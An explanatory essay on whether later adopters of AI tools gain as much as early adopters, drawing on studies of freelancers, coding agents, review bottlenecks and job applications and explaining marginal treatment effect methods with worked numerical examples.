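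Fear of looking bad can also discourage people from using AI. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to sort images into categories. After they gave an answer, an AI system recommended one, and they could switch to it. A human-resources specialist would rate each worker, and the best could return at double the pay. The specialist saw every worker's accuracy, but for some workers she also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Those workers switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for the others, and their accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 79.1%.

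The freelancers gave up accuracy, and with it some chance of better-paid work, even though they knew the specialist had been told to judge them on accuracy. They may have been right to worry about how relying on AI would look. When Almog later asked returning workers to rate each other, they marked a colleague down slightly more for taking three extra AI recommendations than for one wrong answer. But being watched had a similar effect across demographic groups and levels of experience. If embarrassment discourages everyone equally, it slows adoption without particularly holding back the people with the most to gain. Reverse sorting would require it to discourage those people more, as it might a junior employee who already worries about seeming incompetent.

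### How far the two patterns fit together

Weaker workers gain more in many experiments, and better-paid workers started early in Denmark. These facts suggest that later adopters will gain more only if the late adopters in the surveys are like the weaker workers in the experiments. The Danish data give some reason to doubt this, because younger and less experienced workers were more likely to use ChatGPT. Imas reports that each extra year of experience lowered the chance of use by 0.6 percentage points. Inexperienced workers gained most in the call center. If the same is true in Danish offices, the less experienced early adopters tended to have large gains, while the better-paid ones may have had small gains.

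The difference between men and women is even harder to interpret, because none of these studies shows that women gain more or less from AI than men. If they gain about the same, the 16-point gap gives some reason to expect gains to hold as women catch up, but not to rise. Imas describes a study of 595 Norwegian business students in which men were 25% more likely to be heavy users. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for who saw AI use as cheating and who gave up when the first attempt failed. Neither factor is obviously related to how much a person would gain.

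Even when the less educated gain more, the effect on the overall average can be small. In the Argentine experiment, 68% of the less educated and 77% of the more educated had used AI before. Suppose the two groups are equally large and that, within each, people who had used AI gain as much as people who hadn't. Those who had used it would then gain 1.03 standard deviations on average, and those who hadn't would gain 1.07, less than 5% more. Walters's result is a reason not to rely too much on this figure, because most of the difference in Boston did not show up when he adjusted for recorded characteristics. But education alone can't produce a rise nearly as large as the one from 3 to 8 in the worked example.

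### When people choose their own tasks

The experiments also removed obstacles that late adopters face in ordinary work. In the call center, suggestions appeared in the agents' chats without their having to ask. The Argentine participants had one clearly defined task, a short tutorial, and an assistant on the same screen, already loaded with the report. Their pay depended on the result. Among participants given the tool, 81% of the less educated and 86% of the more educated used it. Cruces and colleagues accept that adoption may be more unequal in real workplaces, which could weaken or reverse the equalizing effect.

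Imas describes a trial in Kenya in which Otis and colleagues gave a random group of 640 small-business owners access to an AI mentor through WhatsApp and let them ask it anything. The average effect was zero. Owners whose businesses had been doing well raised their revenue by over 15%, while those whose businesses had been doing badly did about 8% worse. The mentor gave both groups similar advice, but the struggling owners asked about harder, more open-ended problems, where that advice was less useful.

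Other studies in which people used AI in their own way found a similar pattern. Cruces and colleagues cite data on more than 160,000 software developers, in which experienced developers accounted for most of the gains and there was little sign that beginners benefited. These developers chose whether to use AI, so selection could explain part of the difference, but it cannot explain the Kenyan result, because access to the mentor was assigned at random.

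Imas and a co-author explain the disagreement by distinguishing potential gains from realized ones. Experiments that give people a set task, training and time to use the tool measure what AI could add if everyone had that support. Data from ordinary workplaces measure what AI actually adds, which depends on who uses it, how much and how well. On this view, novices could gain more from AI, but skilled workers often gain more in practice.

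This explanation is plausible, but it rests on comparisons between studies that differ in many other ways. A Kenyan shop owner deciding how to attract customers has a harder problem than a support agent answering a question about software, even with the same help. None of these studies gave the same workers the same tool with and without support, so we can't tell how much of the reversal in Kenya came from the freedom to choose questions and how much from the kind of work.

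If the explanation is right, later adopters' gains depend on which barrier to adoption falls. Cheaper subscriptions don't remove the need for training. Imas also describes one of Microsoft's internal Copilot rollouts, in which use jumped when employees got the assistant, soon collapsed because they had no protected time to learn it, and recovered only after managers changed their approach. An employer who builds an assistant into a routine job, as the software company did for its support agents, can reasonably hope that novices will gain more than the average early user. There is less reason to expect this when people get a login and have to find their own uses, and in Kenya the weaker half of users did worse than they would have without the tool.

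## How the gain itself changes while use spreads

In both worked examples, the average gain changed only because new people joined. But an analyst who has used a chatbot from early 2023 to late 2026 now has a far more capable program and years of practice. Her employer may have reorganized the office around AI, and many more of her competitors use it. A third position in the debate is that these changes matter more than the order in which people adopt.

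Better models raise gains for both new and existing users. Users also gain more with practice, but an influx of beginners can lower the average even while every user improves. Firms may also need complementary investment in training, data systems and new ways of dividing up work before a tool is of much use. This investment tends to lower measured gains at first and raise them later, a J-shaped pattern that McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in American manufacturing. Crowding lowers gains when adopters benefit partly from being ahead of people who haven't adopted, because that advantage disappears once the others catch up.

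### Three generations of coding tools

Software development offers good evidence on the size of these changes, because programmers have already used several kinds of AI tool and leave dated records of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Autocomplete tools, which suggest code as the developer types, became widely available in 2022. Agents that write and edit code while the developer supervises arrived in early 2025, and agents that complete a whole task alone followed a few months later.

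By 2025 it was hard to find developers who were similar to AI adopters but did not use AI. Some who showed no public sign of using it may have used it privately, and the rest may have been less active for other reasons. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. For example, they compared someone who adopted an agent in June 2025 with someone who was similarly active in June 2024.

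The main measure is the number of commits, which are saved bundles of related changes to code. About five to seven months after adoption, autocomplete had raised commits by roughly 40%. Supervised agents brought the cumulative effect to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

Part of this growth could reflect a change in who adopted, since the sample's 2022 adopters were more active than its 2025 adopters, and less active developers gained more in percentage terms. But the newer tools also produced larger gains among developers who were about equally active. Autocomplete raised commits by 26% among developers who had been making about three a week, while supervised agents raised them by 79% among those who had been making about four. The difference between these two gains is much larger than the fall from 17% to 12% that perfect sorting produced in the worked example.

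People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would inflate the estimates. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by applying their method to two products without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect on commits. Docker, which packages software to run the same way on different computers, was associated with a lasting rise of 23%. Some of that rise may be a real benefit of Docker, so the bias is roughly 23 points at most, much less than the 109% they estimate for supervised agents alone.

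### Following the developers who adopted first

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made 140% more commits in weeks 11 to 20 after adoption and 199% more in weeks 21 to 30. They may have learned to use it better, or the models may have improved. The mix of users also differed between the two periods, because people who adopted late in 2025 had not yet reached week 30 when the data ended in March 2026.

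Demirer and colleagues dealt with the changing mix of users by looking separately at developers who adopted a tool within three weeks of its release. Nobody joins this group later, so new kinds of users can't change its average gain. Its members also started at almost the same time, so the researchers could match each week since adoption to a calendar date and compare changes in the gain with the release dates of new models.

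For the first Claude Code users, the gain fell from its initial peak and then leveled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's leading models. It rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Gradual learning would be unlikely to produce a jump at that moment, and the first autocomplete users, whose model did not change during the period studied, showed no similar rise. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models explain most of the increase among agent users.

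This is plausible, though it rests on only a few weeks of data after Opus 4.5's release. Autocomplete is also a weak test of learning, because accepting or rejecting a suggested line takes little skill, whereas people may spend months finding better ways to direct an agent. And if the skills people built on older models help them use a new one, latecomers will get less from it at first.

Direct evidence on learning is thin. *Evolving with AI* (2026) reports, based on developers' logs, that the number of characters AI users typed grew by an average of 587 a month, compared with 75 for non-users. Learning could explain that growth, but so could better tools, and people can type more without producing more. Early enthusiasm can also make gains appear to fall with experience. Agents that work alone added 85% to developers' usual commits in the first ten weeks but only 34% in weeks 21 to 30, so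 a ten-week pilot would have overstated the lasting gain by a factor of two and a half.

### Which developers gained most

Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. The least active had been making 0.4 commits a week and the most active 20.7, so the first group gained roughly one extra commit a week and the second 13. If casual programmers adopt later, the average percentage gain could rise as use spreads while the average number of extra commits falls.

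The gains also differed by tool. Five to seven months after adoption, supervised use increased commits by 199% for Claude Code, 94% for OpenAI's Codex and 43% for GitHub's own agent. Demirer and colleagues note that people operate Claude Code mainly by typing commands in a text window, so its adopters may be more sophisticated coders who would benefit more from any tool. Their method cannot distinguish such sorting on gains from a real difference in quality between the tools. Such sorting would be consistent with the larger percentage gains of less active developers, because an expert may contribute to public code only occasionally.

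### Faster coding and slower review

The cumulative effect of 180% on commits shrinks to 50% for the number of projects that developers worked on and 30% for releases, which are versions published for others to use. Before a release, someone has to review the new code, test it and combine it with everyone else's. Demirer and colleagues describe this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage's output grows without limit while human effort stays the same, the most that the next stage's output can be multiplied by is

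(1 − θ)^(−σ / (1 − σ))

Here θ is the percentage by which a 1% rise in the previous stage's output raises the next stage's output, starting from pre-AI levels. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra output from the previous stage can replace human effort, and the formula applies when σ is below 1. The estimates from autocomplete are 0.75 for θ and 0.25 for σ, which give a multiple of 1.59, so even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 59%. Supervised agents have already exceeded that limit, raising the number of files changed by 187%, because they also do some of the later work.

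Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar bottleneck inside companies. Using records from 718 firms, they compared firms that adopted AI coding tools earlier with those that adopted later or not at all. Agents raised lines of code by 30% and commits by 20%. But the number of finished pieces of work recorded in the firms' project-tracking software did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of code for changes. A real increase in output could have been hidden if each piece of work had become bigger, but Chen and Stratton found no sign of this.

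A review bottleneck gets worse as more colleagues adopt AI, which reduces each user's gain. Suppose each of ten developers submits 5 changes a week, and their reviewers can handle 60 in total. AI lets a developer submit 7. If two developers use it, the total rises from 50 to 54, which the reviewers can handle, so each user adds 2 finished changes a week. If all ten use it, they submit 70 changes but only 60 get through, so each adds an average of 1. Even if a study measured the first two developers' gain correctly, applying it to all ten would predict 20 more finished changes a week, twice the actual increase.

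In this example, the firm could restore the gain of 2 by adding enough reviewers to handle 70 changes. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer advises managers to make teams smaller and move people to the later stages, such as merging, releasing and maintaining software. Reviewing less carefully may only postpone the problem. In a study of the coding tool Cursor that Demirer and colleagues cite, the increase in speed was short-lived but the added complexity of the code lasted. Even if later adopters are as capable as early ones, whether they gain as much may therefore depend on what their employers change.

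### Job applications when everyone has help

Competitors can also crowd one another. Apple's App Store added 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month before 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of each month's new apps did not rise. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the additional apps were worse or whether more apps were competing for the same attention.

The evidence from job applications is clearer. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (2023) reports an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers in an online labor market. A randomly chosen group got access to software that corrected errors and suggested better wording, and employers hired people in that group more often than the rest. The software was not generative AI, and most competing applicants had no such help.

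In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied job applications on Freelancer.com before and after generative AI let everyone write polished ones with little effort. Before, a noticeably more tailored application (one standard deviation above average) improved a programmer's chance of getting a job as much as asking for $26 less, when most bids were between $30 and $250. Tailoring was a sign of effort, and effort predicted whether the programmer would complete the job. After generative AI spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted success. Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which employers can learn nothing about ability from applications. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

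In April 2023 the same website gave subscribers to its more expensive plans a button that wrote a tailored cover letter. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that access to it made workers 5.2% more likely to hear back from an employer, though this estimate is fragile. After the launch, the link between tailoring and hearing back weakened by 52% overall, and by 36% even among letters written without the button. The share of jobs that led to a hire did not change, so there is no sign that the button got more people hired.

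Coding may be losing value as a signal of ability in the same way. *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI* (Ye, 2025) found that junior developers shifted toward creative projects after GitHub launched Copilot, because such projects showed their ability better than routine code did.

### Why a correct individual gain can mislead

Most estimates of a tool's effect assume that one person's outcome does not depend on who else uses it. Economists call this the stable unit treatment value assumption, and Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their setting may violate it. If the assumption fails, a worker's output, with or without AI, depends on how many others use it.

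Suppose 50 equally good people apply for one job, and an applicant who uses AI is twice as likely to be hired as one who doesn't. Fifty is about the average number of bids per job on Freelancer.com.

| Applicants using AI | Each user's chance | Each non-user's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2.0% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| 25 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 50 | 2.0% | – |

If a researcher gives AI to 25 of 50 applicants by lottery, employers will hire the users twice as often as the others, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. This correctly measures the advantage of using AI when half the applicants use it. But half of the difference arises because the non-users' chances have fallen from 2% to 1.3%. When everyone uses AI, everyone's chance is 2% again, so the total gain is zero.

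In the earlier notation, with take-up p in brackets, the lottery measures Y₁(p) − Y₀(p), while the effect of moving from no use to universal use is Y₁(1) − Y₀(0). Correcting for sorting would not make the two equal, because all 50 applicants are identical.

A contest for a single job is an extreme case. An accountant who finishes a report in half the time doesn't slow down accountants at other firms. Crowding is a bigger concern in sales and advertising, and in any study that measures revenue. The successful Kenyan shop owners who earned over 15% more with an AI mentor may have taken some of those sales from their neighbors.

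### Comparing cohorts and dates

To partly separate these forces, researchers can group users by when they adopted AI and measure each group's gain more than once. For example, a company could give AI to volunteers in 2025 and to an equal number of their colleagues in 2026.

| | Gain in 2025 | Gain in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted in 2025 | 12% | 18% |
| Adopted in 2026 | – | 13% |

The average gain among users rises from 12% in 2025 to 15.5% in 2026, even though the newcomers gain 5 points less than the volunteers in 2026. Both groups have the same models and face the same competition that year, so the gap reflects the volunteers' extra year of practice and any lasting difference in how well AI suits the two groups. The volunteers' own gain rises by 6 points from 2025 to 2026. A change in the mix of users can't explain this increase, as long as the researcher keeps counting volunteers who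 give up on the tool. The increase reflects both their extra practice and everything that changed for all users, including better models, the company's investments and crowding.

Let L be the effect of a year's practice, S the lasting advantage of the volunteers, and M the combined effect of the changes that apply to everyone. If each adds the same number of points wherever it applies, the two comparisons give

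S + L = 5

M + L = 6

Comparing each group in its first year (13% and 12%) gives M − S = 1, which already follows from the other two equations. That leaves three unknowns and only two independent equations, so the researcher needs separate evidence on one of the unknowns. The researcher could estimate L from a period in which the model, the workplace and take-up barely changed. If a year's practice adds 2 points, then S is 3 and M is 4, so later adopters do gain less on equal terms, and improvements elsewhere have hidden the difference. If practice adds 5 points, then S is 0 and there is no sorting.

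M still combines several forces. A new model reaches every firm on a known date, so a sudden rise across many firms then probably comes from the model. Crowding depends on how many colleagues or competitors use AI, so comparing teams with the same model but different take-up could reveal it. This comparison works only if take-up differs for reasons unrelated to how much the teams stood to gain.

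## Measuring gains from the most willing to the most reluctant users

An average across current AI users could not show whether the next people to adopt would gain less, even if every worker had the same model on the same date. Economists study that question with the marginal treatment effect (MTE), the mean gain of people at a given level of reluctance to adopt. In *From LATE to MTE*, Cornelissen, Dustmann and colleagues (2015) trace the idea to Anders Björklund and Robert Moffitt, who in 1987 defined a "marginal gain" as the gain of people whom a small change in cost would move into a program. From 1999 onward, James Heckman and Edward Vytlacil developed the idea further, replacing the change in cost with a change in the probability of taking part, which puts everyone on one scale regardless of what is holding them back.

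### Ranking people by reluctance

Imagine lining up a company's workers from the most to the least willing to use an AI assistant. Each worker's place in the line is a number, u, which measures reluctance and runs from 0 for the keenest to 1 for the most reluctant. Someone at 0.25 is more reluctant than a quarter of the workforce. In the model that Heckman and Vytlacil (2005), in *Structural Equations, Treatment Effects and Econometric Policy Evaluation*, set out, a person adopts if

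P ≥ u

Here P is the share of workers who would adopt under the conditions that this person faces, such as the price, the training on offer and the employer's rules. If conditions are good enough for 30% take-up, everyone up to 0.3 in the line adopts. When conditions improve, P rises and the next people in the line join them. The marginal treatment effect is then

MTE(u) = mean of Y₁ − Y₀ among people with reluctance u

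The curve shows the mean gain at each level of reluctance because two equally reluctant people can gain different amounts. Its definition doesn't specify why people are reluctant. One worker may expect little from the tool, while another expects a lot but has a boss who disapproves of it. The definition therefore covers workforces in which the people with the most to gain adopt first as well as those in which they adopt last.

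If the curve falls as reluctance rises, people are sorting on gains, meaning that those who gain the most are the most willing to adopt. If it rises, the sorting is reversed, and if it is flat, early users gain as much as later ones would. The curve can also change direction. For Suri's Kenyan maize farmers, it would fall and then rise if those who never planted hybrid seed were also the most reluctant.

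In the worked example with equal costs, where gains were spread evenly between 0 and 20%, the curve is a straight line:

MTE(u) = 20 − 20u

A worker at 0.3 gains 14%. Exactly 30% of the workforce adopted when the cost was also 14%. In the example with unequal costs, workers adopted in the opposite order and the curve was 20u.

### Every average is an average of the curve

The gain among users, the average gain and the other averages in this debate are all averages of this curve over different ranges of reluctance. The average of a straight line over a range is its height at the midpoint. At 30% take-up, users occupy the range from 0 to 0.3, so their average gain on the falling line is its height at 0.15, which is 17.

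| People | Range of u | Falling curve (20 − 20u) | Flat curve | Rising curve (20u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users at 30% take-up | 0 to 0.3 | 17 | 10 | 3 |
| Non-users at 30% take-up | 0.3 to 1 | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| Everyone | 0 to 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Compliers with an offer that raises take-up from 30% to 80% | 0.3 to 0.8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |

The last row is the local average treatment effect (LATE), the mean gain among people who use the tool because an offer persuaded them to. It can be higher or lower than the average gain, and it changes with the offer. Two flawless trials of the same assistant in the same company can therefore produce different estimates if their offers persuade different people. Heckman and Vytlacil warn that an estimate from a valid instrument can be further from the number a policymaker needs than a crude comparison.

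Conditions can differ between workplaces, so a worker in one may use the assistant while an equally willing worker in another does not. Suppose a company has two offices of equal size with the same falling curve of gains, but take-up is 20% in the first and 60% in the second. Users gain 18 on average in the first office and 14 in the second. The second office has three times as many users, so the average across all users is 15. If take-up were 40% in both offices, the company would have the same number of users, but their average gain would be 16. With uneven take-up, the keenest fifth of workers use the assistant in both offices, but those between 0.2 and 0.6 on the curve use it only in the second, so they count half as much in the average.

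### How total output reveals individual gains

Nobody can observe a worker's gain, but an employer can observe the average output of a group. If we count non-users as zero, the assistant's contribution per member of the workforce is the area under the curve from 0 up to the current take-up, p. For the falling curve, that is

20p − 10p²

This gives 5.1 at 30% take-up and 9.6 at 80%, as in the worked example. The slope is 20 − 20p, which is the height of the curve at p and so the gain of the next adopter. For example, when take-up rises from 30% to 31%, the contribution rises by 0.139, from 5.1 to 5.239. This increase comes from 1% of the workforce, so those people gain 13.9 each on average, close to the slope of 14 at 30% take-up.

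Heckman and Vytlacil's method, called local instrumental variables, measures how gains vary with users' reluctance to adopt. A researcher finds something that changes take-up without otherwise affecting productivity, plots average output against the resulting take-up, and measures the slope at each point. A straight line means that gains do not vary with reluctance. If the line flattens as take-up rises, later adopters gain less.

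### Two offers and a control group

Two levels of take-up and a control group are enough to compare willing users with more reluctant ones, though few employers will have enough levels to plot a smooth line. Suppose a company randomly divides its workers into three groups. The first has no access to the assistant. The second is only offered a license, which 30% take up, and its average output is 5.1% higher than the first group's. The third gets a license and training, after which 80% use the assistant, and its average output is 9.6% higher than the first group's.

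Gain of people who use it after a plain offer: 5.1 ÷ 0.3 = 17

Gain of people added by training: (9.6 − 5.1) ÷ (0.8 − 0.3) = 9

Because people were assigned to groups at random, about 30% of the trained group would have accepted a plain offer. The company can't tell which people these are, but it doesn't need to. They account for 5.1 points of the increase, so the other 4.5 must come from the 50% who adopted because of the training.

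If the company had compared only the trained group with the control group, it would have found a gain of 9.6 ÷ 0.8, or 12. That is the correct average for the 80% who used the assistant, but it hides the difference between 17 and 9. Cornelissen and colleagues criticize, for the same reason, the common practice of using an instrument with many values, such as distance to a college, to produce a single estimate that blends the gains of very different people.

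The trial yields only two averages, so it can't show how gains vary among people between 0.3 and 0.8. They might all gain about 9, or half might gain 18 and the other half nothing. A third offer that brought take-up to 55% would distinguish these cases. The training offer must also change take-up by a lot. If it had raised take-up only from 30% to 40%, the researcher would have divided the difference in output by 0.1 instead of 0.5, making any random error in the estimated gain five times as large.

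### How a training offer can mislead

The calculation is correct only if a lottery actually determines who gets which offer, the offers affect output only by changing who uses the assistant, training deters nobody from using it, and one person's use does not affect another's output. AI training could violate any of these conditions.

Even if a lottery is fair, what happens after the draw can bias the results. Managers may send their best people on the course in place of those who were drawn. Workers who find the assistant useless may stop reporting their output, and the researcher would then overstate the gain by comparing only those who remain.

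Training can also change output directly. A two-day course takes two days away from work, and it may teach things that are useful without AI. More seriously, it may help the 30% who would have used the assistant anyway get more from it. If training raised their gain from 17% to 22%, output in the trained group would be 11.1% higher than in the control group. The researcher would calculate that the newcomers gained 12%, when they actually gained 9%. For the newcomers' gain to appear as large as the first users', training would have to raise the first users' gain by more than 13 points, so this error is more likely to understate the difference than to hide it completely.

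Even without this error, the newcomers' gain of 9 includes the effect of training, unlike the first users' gain of 17. The company can avoid both problems by encouraging use without teaching anything, for example by paying people a small sum to try the assistant or by scrapping an approval form. Heckman and Vytlacil give similar examples, such as a cut in tuition fees that changes who goes to college but not what a student learns there.

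Some people may use the assistant if they can explore it alone but refuse it if it comes with a compulsory course. Others may be put off by a session about AI's mistakes. Suppose training brings in 55% of workers, who gain 9, but drives away 5%, who would have gained 17. Take-up rises by 50 percentage points, but the calculation gives a gain of 8.2 instead of 9. Vytlacil proved that, when offers are random, assuming that nobody is deterred is equivalent to assuming that workers can be ranked on a single line from willing to reluctant.

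When this assumption fails, some estimates are affected more than others. *Marginal Treatment Effects and Monotonicity* (2024) considers court cases randomly assigned to judges of varying leniency. A reliable estimate of the gain among the treated requires the most lenient judge overall to be the most lenient in every case, and an estimate for the untreated requires the strictest judge overall to be the strictest in every case. Both requirements are more demanding than those for a LATE. Estimates of the average gain do not need the assumption, but they require the researcher to extrapolate correctly beyond the data.

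Crowding can look like sorting on gains. In the earlier example of ten developers with a review bottleneck, two AI users added 4 finished changes a week to the team's total, and ten users added 10. A researcher who compared teams at 20% and 100% take-up would conclude that the first two users gained 2 changes each and the other eight gained 0.75 each, even though all ten developers were identical. Heckman and Vytlacil explicitly leave effects like crowding out of their model.

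Workers without a license may still use a free chatbot. Offering licenses then moves some people from no AI to the assistant and others from one AI tool to another, and a single ranking by reluctance may not describe both choices. *Identification in Multiple Treatment Models under Discrete Variation* (Kamat, Norris and Pecenco, 2023) develops a method for such cases and applies it to Head Start, a US preschool program. Many children who did not get a place went to another preschool instead. An earlier analysis had concluded that the program's benefits came from children who would otherwise have attended no preschool, and this conclusion held under weaker assumptions. The earlier analysis had also found a benefit from expanding the program slightly, but that result generally depended on the stronger assumptions. An AI trial in which half the control group uses a chatbot could face the same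 difficulty.

### Why one offer says nothing about those who decline

Many trials make only one offer and give the control group no access. Suppose a lottery assigns licenses to claims handlers, and 30% of the winners use theirs. If winners settle an average of 9.6 claims a day and losers settle 9, the users gain 2 claims a day on average (0.6 ÷ 0.3).

The trial also shows how productive the two kinds of handler are without AI. Winners who ignore their licenses settle 8.4 claims a day. Since 70% of the losers resemble them, the other 30% must settle 10.4 a day for the losers to average 9. Without the assistant, the people who accept the offer would have settled 2 more claims a day than the decliners. Kowalski (2018), in *How to Examine External Validity Within an Experiment*, calls this comparison the untreated outcome test and notes that it works even when nobody in the control group has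 access.

But this is selection on levels, which is separate from how much the decliners would gain from the assistant. The trial contains no evidence on their gains, because no decliner in either group was observed using it. The results would be the same whether the assistant would lower their output by 1 claim a day or raise it by 5. Recruiting ten times as many handlers would not help, and adjusting for age and job title could miss most of any difference in gains between decliners and users, as adjusting for recorded characteristics did in Walters's study of charter schools.

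Researchers sometimes avoid the problem by pushing every participant to use the tool. They then learn the average gain among participants, but not whether willing users gain more than reluctant ones. Kowalski advises against this unless the eventual policy would also be compulsory. If use would be voluntary, the trial should let people decline as they would in practice.

### Learning from people who adopt without an offer

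Researchers can learn more from a trial if some of the control group can get the treatment too. Kowalski shows this with a hypothetical trial in which a health insurer sends randomly chosen customers a brochure about a plan that pays for gym membership. Of the customers who receive the brochure, 60% enroll in the plan, compared with 25% of those who don't.

| Customers | Monthly cost to the insurer in the plan | Monthly cost outside the plan |
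|---|---|---|
| Enroll without a brochure | $452 | Unknown |
| Enroll because of the brochure | $380 | $430 |
| Decline despite the brochure | Unknown | $490 |

The plan saves $50 a month on each customer who enrolls because of the brochure, which is all a standard analysis would measure. Customers' costs outside the plan rise with their reluctance to enroll, from $430 to $490. If that pattern also holds for the keenest customers, they would cost at most $430 outside the plan, so the insurer loses at least $22 a month on each one it enrolls. These customers may already have been paying for gyms themselves. If an insurer relied on the $50 saving and offered the plan elsewhere without the brochure, it would attract only the keenest customers and lose money on them.

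The argument assumes that the pattern continues among the most willing people. Kowalski supports this assumption with body mass index, which the insurer recorded before the trial and which also rises with reluctance. An employer that tested an AI assistant could check the assumption more directly by looking up how much each worker produced before the trial. But the comparison works only if the most willing workers used the same assistant, not a weaker free one.

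### Extrapolating to the most reluctant

In the three-group trial, 20% of workers still declined the assistant after training. One way to estimate their gain is to assume the curve is a straight line. The plain-offer users, whose range has its midpoint at 0.15, gained 17 on average. The people added by training, with a midpoint of 0.55, gained 9. A line through these two points falls by 8 over 0.4, which gives 20 − 20u again. At 0.9, the midpoint of the last group, the estimated gain is 2.

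*Beyond LATE with a Discrete Instrument* (Brinch, Mogstad and Wiswall, 2017) shows how to recover a curve from an instrument with only a few values by assuming the curve has a particular shape. If there are only two levels of take-up, and the control group can also get the treatment, the researcher must assume that outcomes with and without treatment both change linearly with reluctance. The paper applies the method to the effects of family size on children. These effects varied in size and even in direction, and families acted as though they knew something about what the effects would be for them.

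Assuming a straight line can have large practical implications. In another of Kowalski's invented trials, 20% of patients choose same-day hip surgery when an overnight stay is the default, and 75% do when same-day surgery is the default. Same-day surgery lowers the rate of later fractures by 5 percentage points among patients who follow the default. A straight line implies that it lowers the rate by about 11 points among the most willing fifth but would raise it by 1.6 points among those who decline even when it is the default. The line crosses zero at about 78% take-up, which implies that a hospital should stop expanding there. But the data contain no same-day operations on patients beyond the most willing 75%, so this recommendation depends on the assumption. The estimated gain of 2 for the last fifth of workers in the worked example also depends on it, and is correct only because the curve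 in that example is straight.

A more cautious researcher can report a range. Suppose we assume only that no group of workers would lose more than 10% on average or gain more than 40%. The 80% who used the assistant contribute 9.6 percentage points to the average gain across the whole workforce. The remaining 20% could subtract up to 2 points or add up to 8, so the average gain lies between 7.6% and 17.6%. If the company had made only the plain offer, the range would run from −1.9% to 33.1%. As Heckman and Vytlacil showed, the width of such a range depends on how much of the take-up scale the data cover. If we also assume that gains keep falling as reluctance rises, the last group can gain at most 9% and the upper limit drops to 11.4%, though the Kenyan maize farmers are a reason to be careful with that assumption.

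Mogstad, Santos and Torgovitsky (2018), in *Using Instrumental Variables for Inference About Policy Relevant Treatment Parameters*, turned this reasoning into a general method. A computer finds the lowest and highest values of the desired average among all the curves that fit the data and the researcher's assumptions. They illustrated the method with simulated data in which the outcome is yes or no and an instrument produces take-up of 35%, 60% or 70%. They wanted to estimate the mean effect on people between 0.35 and 0.9 on the scale from most willing to most reluctant, a range that extends well beyond the data. The true value is an increase of 4.6 percentage points.

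| What the researcher uses | Lowest possible effect | Highest possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| A single standard estimate | −42.1 points | 50.0 points |
| All the relevant averages in the data | −13.8 | 40.7 |
| The same, assuming outcomes with and without treatment both fall with reluctance | −9.5 | 7.7 |
| The same, also assuming the curves are smooth | 0.0 | 6.7 |

Even with all the data, we can't tell whether the treatment helps or harms these people. Only the assumptions about shape narrow the range enough to be useful, but researchers who use this method must state them. The method also shows that modest extrapolations are safer. In this example, the upper and lower limits are almost equal for people between 0.35 and any point from 0.6 to 0.7. Similarly, a company that has observed 80% take-up can say much more about going to 85% than about making the assistant compulsory.

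### The gain of the people a policy would add

An employer who is deciding whether to expand access doesn't need the average gain of the whole workforce. It needs the mean gain of the people its plan would add, which economists call the policy-relevant treatment effect:

policy-relevant effect = change in average output ÷ change in take-up

Suppose 30% of people use the assistant and the falling curve applies. A discount that raises use to 50% would add people who gain 12 on average, while requiring everyone to use it would add people who gain 7 on average. Using the average gain of 10 would therefore underestimate the gain per person added by the discount and overestimate it for the requirement.

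Policies that add equal numbers of users can also produce different average gains. In the earlier example, the company has 20% take-up in one office and 60% in the other. If it raises take-up by 10 points in each, the newcomers gain 15 in the first office and 7 in the second, or 11 on average. If it instead raises take-up by a quarter of its existing level in each office, to 25% and 75%, it adds just as many people, but three-quarters of them are in the second office, where the remaining workers are all fairly reluctant. The newcomers' average gain is then 8.75.

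These calculations assume that the new policy adds users in the same order, from most willing to most reluctant. Kowalski points out that someone who ignores a letter may respond to a phone call. Similarly, free licenses would attract workers short of money, while training in working hours would attract those short of time. If these groups gain different amounts, a trial of training is a poor guide to the gains from free licenses, even if both policies raise take-up from 30% to 50%.

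### Returns to college

Carneiro, Heckman and Vytlacil (2010), in *Estimating Marginal Returns to Education*, applied these methods to 1,747 white American men, about half of whom had enrolled in college. They used four factors that influenced whether a teenager went to college but, in their view, did not otherwise affect his wages at around age 30: whether his county had a four-year college, what public colleges there charged, and the local levels of earnings and unemployment when he was 17. They also adjusted for ability-test scores, which were related to how close the men lived to a college, and for family background and long-run local conditions.

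Carneiro and colleagues used all this information to predict each man's probability of attending. The usable predictions ran from about 3% to 98%, a much wider spread than the four influences would have produced among otherwise similar men. To combine everyone into one curve, they had to assume that the recorded characteristics were unrelated to the unrecorded ones that affect wages and the decision to attend.

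When they also assumed that the unrecorded characteristics followed a bell curve, the estimated return to a year of college was 28.8% for the men most inclined to attend and −15.6% for the least inclined. The average return was 14.3% for men who went to college and 6.7% across all men. For men who did not go, it would have been −0.7%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A forecaster who applied the college-goers' return to everyone would have predicted more than twice the estimated average. Without the bell-curve assumption, the study could not estimate any of these three averages, because each depends on men at the very ends of the range of inclination to attend.

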